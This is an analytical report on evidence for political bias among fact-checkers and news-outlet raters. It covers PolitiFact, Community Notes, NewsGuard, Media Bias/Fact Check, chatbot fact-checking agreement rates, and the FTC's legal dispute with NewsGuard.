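This is good evidence that Snopes and PolitiFact rarely disagree about the underlying facts, but weaker evidence that they label claims consistently. The researchers looked for explanations after they knew that the ratings differed, and a determined reader can explain most differences between neighbouring ratings. A dataset also contains the ratings without the explanations. Even after Lee and colleagues merged False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True, 193 of the 749 pairs did not match.

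Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they looked at different kinds of claim. Amazeen found that fact-checkers gave consistent verdicts on adverts from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, according to Lee and colleagues. Marietta and colleagues (2015) compared three fact-checkers on broader questions. They agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. The future consequences of debt are harder to check than the claim in an advert, which a reporter can usually look up.

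Markowitz and colleagues report near-complete agreement between PolitiFact and the *Post* on whether Trump's statements were false. This result was almost inevitable, because they compared only statements that appeared in both collections, and the *Post*'s database held only statements the *Post* considered false or misleading. In a better test, the researchers searched that database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True and found only one. But they searched word for word, which would miss paraphrases, and the *Post* may have left some statements out without ever judging them accurate.

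In all these studies, the fact-checkers chose which claims to check. Researchers can avoid this by hiring fact-checkers to rate the same material. Wack and Warren describe one such study, *Fact-checking using AI* (2026) by Renault, Mosleh and colleagues, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that X users had asked chatbots about. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. In an earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, the figure was 64.0% on 100 posts.

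This range matches the one in the table partly by coincidence, since the studies used different scales. But the hired fact-checkers followed no house style that could explain their disagreements, and no organisation had picked the posts because they looked easy to settle. An AI model that agrees with a fact-checker about 60% of the time on such posts therefore does about as well as a second fact-checker would, and Grok-3 agreed 57.9% of the time.

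### Why the middle of the scale causes most disputes

Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but disagreed more on ambiguous statements. Markowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern in ratings of Trump's statements. Those that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire nearly always got the *Post*'s harshest rating, four Pinocchios, while those it rated Half True got anything from two to four, seemingly at random. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

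Across the 109 statements that both organisations graded, the correlation between their grades was 0.45. This probably understates their agreement, because the *Post* supplied only statements rated two Pinocchios or more, and leaving out one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation.

Part of the reason for the pattern is that a rating in the middle of a scale has a boundary on each side, while a rating at the end has only one. Two fact-checkers who differ slightly about a wholly invented statistic will both call it false, because the harsher one has no lower rating to use (apart from Pants on Fire). The same slight difference about a half-truth can lead them to choose different ratings.

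Middling statements also usually mix accurate and inaccurate elements, as the claim about environmental awards does, and further research won't settle which element matters most.

Even people who are only reading verdicts have trouble classifying those that fall between true and false. When Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined, the two agreed on 84%. They agreed on 99% of the answers that both had sorted as either true or false. Chatbots differ in a similar way. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had assessed, and only 13.6% were rated true by one and false by the other.

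Fact-checkers agree less on the middle ratings, which is also where the parties differed most in Ostermeier's count. The gap between the parties therefore depends heavily on ratings that a second fact-checker might well have changed. If fact-checkers gave one side the benefit of the doubt, the effect would show up in these ratings, and studies that mostly confirm agreement on blatant falsehoods would miss it. A developer who drops the middle ratings will get more consistent labels but will lose the ones most likely to reveal political bias.

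### Eight strangers and a headline

Unlike another fact-checker, a politically balanced crowd provides a standard that doesn't come from journalists. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of whether such a crowd reaches judgements similar to those of fact-checkers.

Facebook supplied 796 links. Its software had favoured articles on civic or health topics, articles its models predicted were false or misleading, and articles spreading widely. The researchers removed 299 links with no factual claim in the headline or opening lines and 34 that no longer worked, then drew 207 at random from the rest.

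Three experienced freelance fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each judged 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines, though half of the raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Everyone answered seven questions related to each article's accuracy and classified the article as true, misleading, false or can't tell. The researchers averaged the answers to the seven questions into one rating.

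The fact-checkers did not agree especially well. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed for 42.0%, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. On average, a pair of fact-checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of articles, much like those in the 2026 study. They would have agreed on about 41% by chance, given how often they used each category.

The researchers then simulated balanced crowds of different sizes and compared each crowd's average rating with the average of the three fact-checkers.

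| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers with each other, all 207 articles | 0.62 |
| Fact-checkers with each other, 98 non-political articles | 0.69 |
| Fact-checkers with each other, 109 political articles | 0.56 |
| 8 lay raters who saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.58 |
| 12 lay raters who did not see the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.57 |
| 22 lay raters who saw the publisher, with the fact-checkers' average | 0.66 |

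The first two crowds matched the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other, and the differences could be due to chance. The crowd of 22 did significantly better. Larger crowds help because individual mistakes cancel out, but the gain had mostly levelled off by 26 raters. A crowd of 26 who saw the publisher, given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, would rate the first higher 86% of the time. This rose to at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and fell to between 74% and 78% for the others.

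A crowd of ten costs about 90 cents per article, which makes crowds promising for anyone who needs labels in bulk. Allen and colleagues also warn against the common practice of treating one fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a model.

The result is a weaker test for bias than it looks, because the table compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers. An average contains less individual error, so it is easier to match. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.57 with a typical fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. By a similar calculation, the ratings from the crowd of 22 accounted for only about half of the variation that the fact-checkers had in common. The other half may reflect what the fact-checkers learned from their research, mistakes by the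 crowd, or a lean among the fact-checkers that the crowd did not share.

A correlation across all the articles also can't show whether fact-checkers rate one political side more harshly. To test for that, researchers would compare the gap between the crowd's and the fact-checkers' ratings on left-leaning articles with the same gap on right-leaning articles. If fact-checkers were half a point harsher than the crowd on right-leaning articles only, the overall correlation might hardly change.

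Democratic raters agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republican raters did. This could mean that fact-checkers think like Democrats, or that Democrats in this sample were better at spotting falsehoods. Two findings support the second explanation. Republicans also agreed less with the fact-checkers on non-political articles, where party loyalty should matter less. And if the fact-checkers were simply applying a Democratic view, one might expect a crowd made up only of Democrats to match them significantly better than a balanced crowd, but it did not. However, the sample was not nationally representative, and Allen and colleagues advise caution about the party differences.

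### Suspended accounts and low-quality outlets

Balanced crowds are more useful for testing base rates, because researchers can check whether a difference between the parties remains when no journalists do the rating. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* to examine complaints that Twitter punished conservatives unfairly.

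*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a sample of 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of lay people each rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites: 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 that published fake news. By either set of ratings, users of the Trump hashtag had shared about four times as many links to low-quality outlets before the election as users of the Biden hashtag.

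The result also held when only Republicans rated the sites, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. This matters more than the balanced ratings because liberal bias among raters can't easily explain why Republicans distrusted the sites that Trump supporters shared. The researchers found a similar link between conservatism and low-quality sharing in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

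Mosleh and colleagues argue that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, because neutral enforcement would also have been unequal. They don't rule out some bias by Twitter, and they note that their users do not represent Americans in general. The fourfold difference in sharing is close to the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions, but that would show that bias had almost no effect only if the chance of suspension rose in proportion to the number of bad links. Twitter could have suspended people for other reasons, and a neutral rule that caught only the heaviest sharers could have produced a gap much larger than fourfold.

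Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, provide a rare check on PolitiFact's verdicts. They scored Twitter users by the PolitiFact records of the politicians and other public figures those users followed. Users who followed people with worse records also shared news from worse outlets, whether fact-checkers or politically balanced crowds rated the outlets, even after adjusting for the users' estimated ideology. The verdicts therefore contain information about reliability beyond party, since ratings that reflected only party should have predicted little after that adjustment. They could still be too harsh on one party by a fixed amount, which the adjustment for ideology would hide.

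### Notes that both sides approve

Outlet ratings don't show whether individual posts are false. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines individual posts using X's Community Notes, which appear under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. The researchers analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed.

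| | Republican posters | Democratic posters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters approved | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Approved notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republican posts drew 2.3 times as many approved notes as Democratic posts, though the ratio could fall to 1.7 depending on how the researchers inferred party. Republican posts' share of the approved notes was highest on health, at 81.9%, and lowest on the economy, at 63.7%. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, more came from Democrats than from Republicans, so the gap was not simply due to Republicans posting more.

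The ratio of 2.3 is the product of two others. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts, and raters approved those notes about 1.5 times as often. Only approval requires agreement across political lines. Contributors choose which posts to write notes on, and partisans tend to flag the other side. Republican posts could also attract more notes because more people see them, and the random sample of posts doesn't adjust for that.

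Renault and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about partisan contributors. The gap between Republican and Democratic posts was wider among the notes that raters from both sides approved than among all the notes proposed. If Democrats had been adding many unjustified notes to Republican posts, raters should have rejected more of those notes, which would have narrowed the gap. After adjustments for topic, number of followers and other account features, the odds of approval were still 63% higher for notes on Republican posts.

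This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to partisan flagging, but it doesn't establish that Republicans post 2.3 times as much misinformation. Raters judge the note as well as the post, so they would approve notes on Republican posts more often if those notes were better sourced, even if the posts were no worse. The total number of approved notes also depends on how many notes contributors write about each party's posts. Suppose each party published 1,000 equally misleading posts and contributors wrote notes on 600 of the Republican posts and 300 of the Democratic ones. If raters approved half of each, Republican posts would have twice as many approved notes. The higher approval rate for notes on Republican posts is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the total number of approved notes.

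The need for agreement may also keep notes off the most divisive claims. *The trust consensus paradox*, a report by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, draws on more than a year of Community Notes data and describes how hard it is to get agreement on polarising topics. If so, approved notes are a sample of the falsehoods that both sides can recognise, and each party's share of those may differ from its share of all falsehoods.

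### Errors that survive averaging

A balanced crowd has equal numbers from each side, but one side may be more biased than the other. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale. If Republicans rate it one point too high and Democrats one point too low, the average is correct. If Republicans rate it two points too high and Democrats one point too low, the average is 4.5. If everybody also adds a point because the headline sounds plausible, the average is 5.5, however many people take part. Allen and colleagues expect partisan distortions to be roughly symmetrical, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

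Unfamiliarity can cause a shared error of this kind. Allen and colleagues cite research in which people overwhelmingly distrusted news publishers they didn't know. In the study of Twitter suspensions, Democrats and Republicans alike would therefore give an obscure site a low rating, even if it was accurate. If Trump supporters shared more obscure sites than Biden supporters did, this could explain some of the fourfold difference. Using only Republicans' ratings would not remove this effect. Professional fact-checkers' ratings help, since fact-checkers should know more about small outlets, but using these ratings brings back the suspicion of bias that the crowd was meant to remove. Familiarity probably mattered less in the experiment on articles, because hiding the publisher lowered the crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers by only 0.03 to 0.06.

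Someone also has to choose which articles the crowd rates. Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook selected their articles, and they acknowledge that it might have sent easy ones to make crowdsourcing look good. They found that crowds did even better on a set of headlines chosen by researchers, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those. But Facebook had trained its models for spotting suspicious content partly on fact-checkers' past verdicts. If the fact-checkers had overlooked a type of left-wing falsehood, few examples of it might have reached the crowd.

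The crowd may not be fully independent of fact-checkers either. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared note writers with users who reply to tweets with links to professional fact-checks, and found that the two groups agreed on 80.2% of the tweets both had assessed. Agreement was much higher on tweets they considered misleading than on the rest. But notes often rely on professional fact-checks, as Meta's oversight board pointed out, so this agreement may not be independent confirmation, and notes can repeat fact-checkers' mistakes.

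These weaknesses don't all favour the same party, and they affect the studies differently. For example, obscure outlets can't explain the approval gap on Community Notes, and partisan note writers can't explain how Republicans rated news sites. Attributing the whole difference between the parties to the raters would therefore require a separate explanation for each study. It is much more likely that conservatives in these American samples did share more misinformation. The exact ratio is far less certain, as is how much of the gap in PolitiFact's ratings this difference in sharing explains.

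### Who thinks fact-checkers take sides

Allen and colleagues cite a survey, reported by Poynter, in which 70% of Republicans and 50% of Americans overall thought that fact-checkers were biased. This implies that fewer than half of non-Republicans thought so. The survey dates from before 2022, so it doesn't measure opinion since Meta's head of global affairs made the same accusation in January 2025.

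The more recent *@Grok Is This True?* studies AI fact-checkers. In one experiment, 1,592 Americans read fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity. When told which model had written them, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Yet both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. People were apparently reacting more to Grok's name and reputation than to any difference in whose posts the chatbots faulted.

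Perceptions of human fact-checkers could be mistaken in the same way. If Republican politicians did make more false claims, a fair fact-checker would criticise them more often, and their supporters would have reason to feel singled out. Democrats would see little to complain about, even if the fact-checker were biased in their favour. This means that neither the 70% figure nor the confidence of those who see no bias shows whether fact-checkers are biased.

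Perceived bias is a measure of trust, but it still has practical effects, because people who distrust a fact-checker may ignore its corrections, and platforms respond to complaints. Researchers can check some public perceptions against a count. In September 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok judges the claims it checks to be true. Wack and Warren report that the median answer fell between 45% and 54%, in line with their own count of Grok's true and false verdicts. To check the public's view of fact-checkers' bias, researchers would need to know how each claim should have been rated, and even professional fact-checkers disagree about how to rate half-truths.

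## Audits of outlet ratings and the legal dispute over NewsGuard

Companies that rate whole outlets face the same accusation of bias as fact-checkers, and their critics also start by tallying ratings. Writing for the Media Research Center, the conservative group that runs NewsBusters, Vazquez (2023) reported in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that NewsGuard scored liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. A gap of that size could separate a site scoring 80, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible", from one scoring 55, for which it advises caution.

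### What a 25-point gap can show

An average score, like a count of "false" verdicts, reflects both the outlets' conduct and the raters' judgement. NewsGuard's nine criteria make it possible to separate the two, at least partly. Five concern a site's practices, and an outsider can check most of these by looking at the site. The other four depend much more on the analyst's judgement. The table shows how much more often right-leaning outlets would have to fail different criteria to produce the whole gap in average scores.

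| Criteria responsible for the gap | Points at stake | Extra failures among right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, ownership, advert labels, management and authors | 37.5 | 67 per 100 outlets |
| False content and responsible reporting | 40 | 63 per 100 outlets |
| All nine equally | 100 | 25 per 100 outlets |

Bias would be an unlikely explanation in the first case, because a site either names its owner or does not. In the second, the analysts' judgement could be the cause. The Media Research Center's figure is compatible with all three. Average scores for each criterion would be much more informative than average total scores.

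The gap also depends on which outlets are compared. Suppose ten left-leaning outlets average 85 points and ten right-leaning ones average 60. If a critic added five fringe right-wing sites with 15 points each, the gap would grow from 25 points to 40 without any change in NewsGuard's ratings.

In response, NewsGuard points out in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the American government, that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* above the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* above Daily Kos. The first outlet in each pair is more conservative, so the examples show that NewsGuard doesn't automatically score liberal outlets higher. But the company picked the pairs, and they are compatible with a 25-point average gap.

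NewsGuard says that, within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another of bias in their favor. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of neutrality, since one of the groups could be right.

### An audit across nine countries

Lühring and colleagues (2025) examined how NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries had changed over time, which sites NewsGuard had left out, and how scores differed between countries and subjects. The Complexity Science Hub, Lühring's institute in Vienna, describes the study in *NewsGuard* (2025).

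The researchers' check for missing sites is their most useful test for selection bias. NewsGuard chooses most sites by web traffic. The researchers searched by hand for sites missing from the database in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that it included nearly every news site with substantial traffic. The missing sites did not lean systematically to either side. This makes it unlikely that NewsGuard produced the gap by seeking out bad conservative sites, at least among sites with many readers.

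The ratings had also stayed consistent since 2022. This is evidence against analysts changing their standards with the political mood, but a constant political bias would also produce consistent ratings.

American sources averaged 57 points on NewsGuard's scale, compared with 65 in France, 71 in Italy and 77 in Germany and Austria. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources averaged nearly twice the score of right-leaning ones, and the researchers saw the same pattern in the United States. Right-leaning outlets may be less reliable in all three countries, or NewsGuard may be biased against them in all three.

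Lühring thinks an inherent bias is unlikely. She says the American media system is "flooded" with right-wing sources that tend not to follow professional editorial practices, and that small, highly partisan sites often lack transparency measures. Her explanation is plausible, and the first row of the table suggests a way to test it. If she is right, much of the gap should come from missing corrections policies and undisclosed owners.

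She also cites research in which misinformation circulates more on the right. Some of that research uses outlet ratings to identify misinformation, so it can't independently confirm those ratings. The studies with politically balanced crowds are better support, because ordinary Republicans also distrusted the sites that Trump supporters shared.

Published criteria do not rule out bias either, because applying the one on false content still requires the analyst's judgement. Suppose an analyst tolerated up to five false stories from a liberal site but only three from a conservative one. If each site published four, the conservative site could lose the 22 points for false content and the 18 for responsible reporting, while the liberal site kept all 40. The analyst could cite four real falsehoods to support the lower rating, and its readers would not see that the liberal site had been treated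 more leniently.

Auditors would have to compare sites with similar records of falsehood to find such a double standard. NewsGuard's licence makes this harder to do in public. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) report in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that NewsGuard allowed them to print only five example ratings, so other researchers need their own subscription to repeat the work.

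One of the five was for Fox News, which had 57 points in late 2022. Many studies treat every site below 60 as untrustworthy, so a score three points higher would have changed whether they counted each link to Fox as misinformation. Lasser, who worked on both studies, warns that dividing sites into two groups makes estimates of misinformation fluctuate as the database changes, and recommends using the full scale.

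### One editor and a points system

Media Bias/Fact Check, the website whose ratings Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to reproduce, received a much harsher audit in July 2026. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argued that its methods fall short of basic academic standards.

They first object that academics misdescribe who does the rating. Dave Van Zandt alone owns and operates the company and makes all final editorial decisions, and according to the site, he is not a journalist. Yet researchers often call the company an independent fact-checking organisation. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found no paper that adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions. Lin and colleagues, for example, wrote that "a team of researchers and journalists" maintained the site.

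Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated on 19 August 2026, says that contractors, volunteers and researchers may contribute evidence, but that the site's primary editor has the final say so that ratings are consistent. One editor may well be more consistent than a changing panel, but nobody can measure how much the results depend on that editor without a second, independent rating of the same outlets.

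A review must cover at least ten headlines and five full stories. If 20% of an outlet's stories were false, as at outlet L in the earlier example, five chosen at random would include no false story about a third of the time. Reviewers may read far more than the minimum. They also rely on other people's fact-checks, so the problems of fact-checking affect the outlet's rating too.

The site grades an outlet's factual reporting on four scales from 0 to 10, where lower is better:

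Factual score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

The first scale counts uncorrected failures over the past five years, up to ten, including cases of misinformation that the site has documented itself. It does not divide them by the number of articles the outlet published or the number that fact-checkers examined. Suppose two equally accurate outlets each score 1 for sourcing, 1 for transparency and 2 for one-sidedness. If fact-checkers have caught three errors at the first and six at the second because they checked the second twice as often, the first scores 1.9 and is rated "High" for factual reporting, while the second scores 3.1 and is rated "Mostly Factual". Selection bias among fact-checkers can therefore lower an outlet's rating even if every fact-check is correct.

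The last scale, one-sidedness, measures balance and emotional language rather than accuracy. The top rating, "Very High", requires a score of exactly 0, so an openly partisan magazine could not earn it under the published rules even if it never printed a false sentence. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that this makes centrist reporting more factual by definition. They are right, but the effect is usually small because one-sidedness can add at most one point out of ten.

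Political position matters much more in the site's separate credibility rating. An outlet earns up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for its political position, up to two for traffic and one for existing for ten years. It can lose one or two points if its country restricts the press. In the site's worked example, the *Bangkok Post* gets five points. Only the newspaper's political position changes in the table.

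| Political position | Factual reporting | Position | Traffic | Age | Press freedom | Total | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 | Medium |
| Left-Center or Right-Center (actual) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | Medium |
| Least Biased | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 6 | High |

If the rating site moved the newspaper to "Least Biased", the newspaper would rise from medium to high credibility even though its factual reporting would still be only "Mixed". A new left-wing or right-wing site with little traffic and a "High" factual rating would get only four points, three for its facts and one for its position, which means medium credibility. A developer who used the credibility rating as a truthfulness score would therefore rank the large centrist newspaper above the small partisan site, even though the partisan site has the better factual record.

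These ratings also count an outlet's political views as bias, even when its reporting is fair. An outlet's positions on economic and social policy make up 70% of its bias score, while the balance of its news and the slant of its editorials make up 15% each. Suppose an outlet favours a generous welfare state (−5) and moderately liberal social policies (−5), but scores a perfect 0 for both news and editorials. Its total is −3.5, so the site labels it "Left-Center" and takes one point off its credibility score.

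Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues criticize the economic scale in particular. They quote a version that defined the far-left end by full government ownership of industry, and argue that this definition would make the state-directed economies of Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy left-wing. By 19 August Media Bias/Fact Check was defining communism by common ownership instead, which answers part of the objection. It also acknowledges that it designed its scale mainly for American politics. That is reasonable for American readers, but it means a foreign outlet can lose credibility points for views that are ordinary in its own country.

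### How far the ratings have spread

To find out how widely researchers use Media Bias/Fact Check, Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues started with papers in the Scopus database that mentioned the site. They followed citations to and from those papers, then repeated the search from each new paper that also mentioned it. Of the 10,642 papers they collected, 372 (3.5%) mentioned the site. Among the 4,051 papers that contained the word "misinformation", 263 (6.5%) did.

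These percentages are rough. Starting from papers that mention the site could overstate how common it is, and some papers mention the site without using it. Missing texts and pooled datasets could hide other uses. The influential papers matter more than the percentages. Of the 32 papers in the collection that mentioned the site and had at least 50 citations, eight developed ways to detect misinformation. A model trained on the site's ratings could carry the site's preference for the political centre into later systems whose users have never heard of the site.

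The critics also argue that the American idea of a "liberal media" owes much to a long conservative campaign to discredit the press, and that Media Bias/Fact Check builds this idea into its data by rating mainstream outlets as left of centre. In their view, the ratings reflect "hegemony", meaning ideas that a ruling class has made seem like common sense.

This is roughly the opposite of the Media Research Center's complaint, and it doesn't support the charge that raters are too hard on conservatives. It also doesn't show that the ratings are wrong, because an idea's political origins don't determine whether it is true, and Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues did not test the factual ratings against a sample of each outlet's articles. A badly designed rubric can still distinguish Reuters from a site that invents cancer cures. Their criticism of the scoring is much stronger than their account of its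 politics. It justifies keeping the credibility rating out of training data, but not their broader demand that researchers stop using the site altogether.

Media Bias/Fact Check gives low credibility ratings to more outlets on the right than on the left. In *About This Data*, it attributes this to partisan disinformation networks and anti-science editorial positions, but also to "the nature and volume of the submissions". If submissions affect which outlets it reviews, a count of low-credibility outlets on each side has the same selection problem as a tally of fact-checks.

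### Whether agreement between raters is reassuring

Defenders of outlet ratings usually argue that different raters agree. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 domains in total, and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. They concluded that experts broadly agree about which outlets are better than others.

Some of this agreement comes from shared inputs:

- The Iffy index, with 1,388 domains, consists of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check had given low credibility. The two sets are bound to agree to some extent.
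- Media Bias/Fact Check relies on fact-checkers affiliated with the International Fact-Checking Network. A third set, covering 60 domains, came from eight fact-checkers whom researchers recruited through the same network.
- Lasser and colleagues built a fourth set, covering 4,767 domains, from lists by media and fact-checking organisations.

The other two sets are more independent. NewsGuard's analysts write their own assessments, and Ad Fontes Media, an American company, has at least three people rate each article, including one each from the left, right and centre. The two sets had 264 domains in common. Their agreement is better evidence than a match between Media Bias/Fact Check and a list derived from it, and a shared left-wing lean is less likely to explain it because Ad Fontes uses politically mixed panels.

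A high correlation can also hide disagreement about contested outlets. Any competent rater will put Reuters far above Natural News, which scores near the bottom of every set, and many such easy cases will raise the correlation. The table shows some harder cases, on a scale that Lin and colleagues adjusted to run from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest).

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Eight fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
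|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The raters nearly agree about Fox News but disagree more about Common Dreams, a left-wing site. The eight fact-checkers trusted Common Dreams and Raw Story, also on the left, less than they trusted Breitbart and Newsmax on the right. A simple preference for left-wing outlets would not produce that order, but these few examples can't rule out a smaller bias toward the left.

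Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score, using a statistical method that finds the pattern the sets have most in common. That pattern accounted for 68% of the variation, but the figure probably overstates the agreement between the sets. The researchers used software to fill in the many missing ratings and kept the version in which the sets correlated best. They also treated several measures from the same rater as separate, though some were averages of its other measures.

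Some of those measures were for lack of political bias, so outlets get a higher combined score for being near the centre as well as for being accurate. The credibility rating works in much the same way.

The published version of the combined score leaves out NewsGuard, so it can be used to check how NewsGuard ranks the pairs of outlets in its complaint. Like NewsGuard, it ranks the *Daily Caller* (0.47) above Daily Kos (0.41), but it ranks MSNBC (0.59) above Fox News (0.53), while NewsGuard ranks Fox higher. NewsGuard rated Fox more favorably relative to MSNBC than the other raters did, although the combined score uses ratings from 2022 and either network may have changed since.

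Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings does not correct a bias that all the raters share. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later dataset inspired by their work, says several raters have independently assessed many popular domains. But raters borrow from one another, as the Iffy index does, and even grade one another. PIEGraph's *Methods and Data*, which describes a research tool built on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, cites that site's perfect score of 100 from NewsGuard. The score shows that the site met NewsGuard's criteria but does not establish that its ratings of other outlets are right.

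Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think that the raters agree because they all absorb the same conventional opinions, but they offer no test of this.

### The government's case against NewsGuard

The American government has acted on the charge of bias under competition law. On 20 May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena. Its 31 parts covered the company's ratings, methods, customers and finances since 2018.

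The Commission's chairman, Ferguson, wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that it was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had unlawfully agreed to use lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate where they placed adverts. The demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding in that investigation. This theory does not depend on whether the ratings are accurate. Competitors could break the law by agreeing to boycott outlets even if those outlets deserved their low grades, and an advertiser acting alone could lawfully rely on a biased rating.

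But Ferguson had already complained about the ratings themselves. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The next month he said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard cites these remarks as evidence that he wanted to punish it for its opinions. Ferguson replies that officials commonly announce enforcement priorities, and that the investigation's breadth shows he did not single out NewsGuard.

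The Commission also acted through its review of a merger in which Omnicom, an advertising company, would buy its rival Interpublic and become the world's largest advertising agency. In June 2025 the Commission approved the deal on the condition that Omnicom make no agreements to direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, and other commenters said the wording might not achieve its aim. In September the Commission expanded its definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

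The final order doesn't name NewsGuard, and Ferguson stresses that it applies to any similar service. But the new wording closely matches what NewsGuard sells. It also classes a judgement about accuracy as a political viewpoint, which goes much further than saying that some raters are biased. Under that definition, Omnicom could not use a rating even if an audit had shown it to be perfectly fair.

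On 16 January 2026, NewsGuard filed a *Petition to Quash* (2026) asking the Commission to withdraw its demand. On 6 February it sued in a federal court in Washington. NewsGuard argued that the Commission was retaliating against speech protected by the First Amendment and that the demand was an unreasonable search. It had already handed over more than 40,000 pages. It said its legal costs equalled nearly 30% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, and that its share of the market for such services was less than 0.1%.

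The two sides disagree about how much the Commission still wanted. NewsGuard says a staff letter of 15 January still required it to produce everything in the original demand. According to Ferguson, staff declared in the same letter that the demand was satisfied except for five of its 31 parts, and narrowed four of those. He quotes NewsGuard's own petition as acknowledging this, so the company's description looks overstated. The remaining parts still covered NewsGuard's customers and its methods for rating outlets.

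Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026) reports that a judge called the Commission's demands "exceedingly broad" at a hearing on 4 March. Breadth alone was not enough for NewsGuard to win a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the Commission while the case continued. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* describes Judge Dabney Friedrich as doubtful that the company could show irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later ruling could not undo. That same month, the Commission refused the petition to withdraw its demand.

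The Commission then dropped the demand on 16 April. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, it told the court that it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They accepted conditions much like Omnicom's, which bar them from using such ratings to direct clients' money unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made its position worse because it closed off more potential customers. Friedrich denied the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to apply again. NewsGuard appealed immediately.

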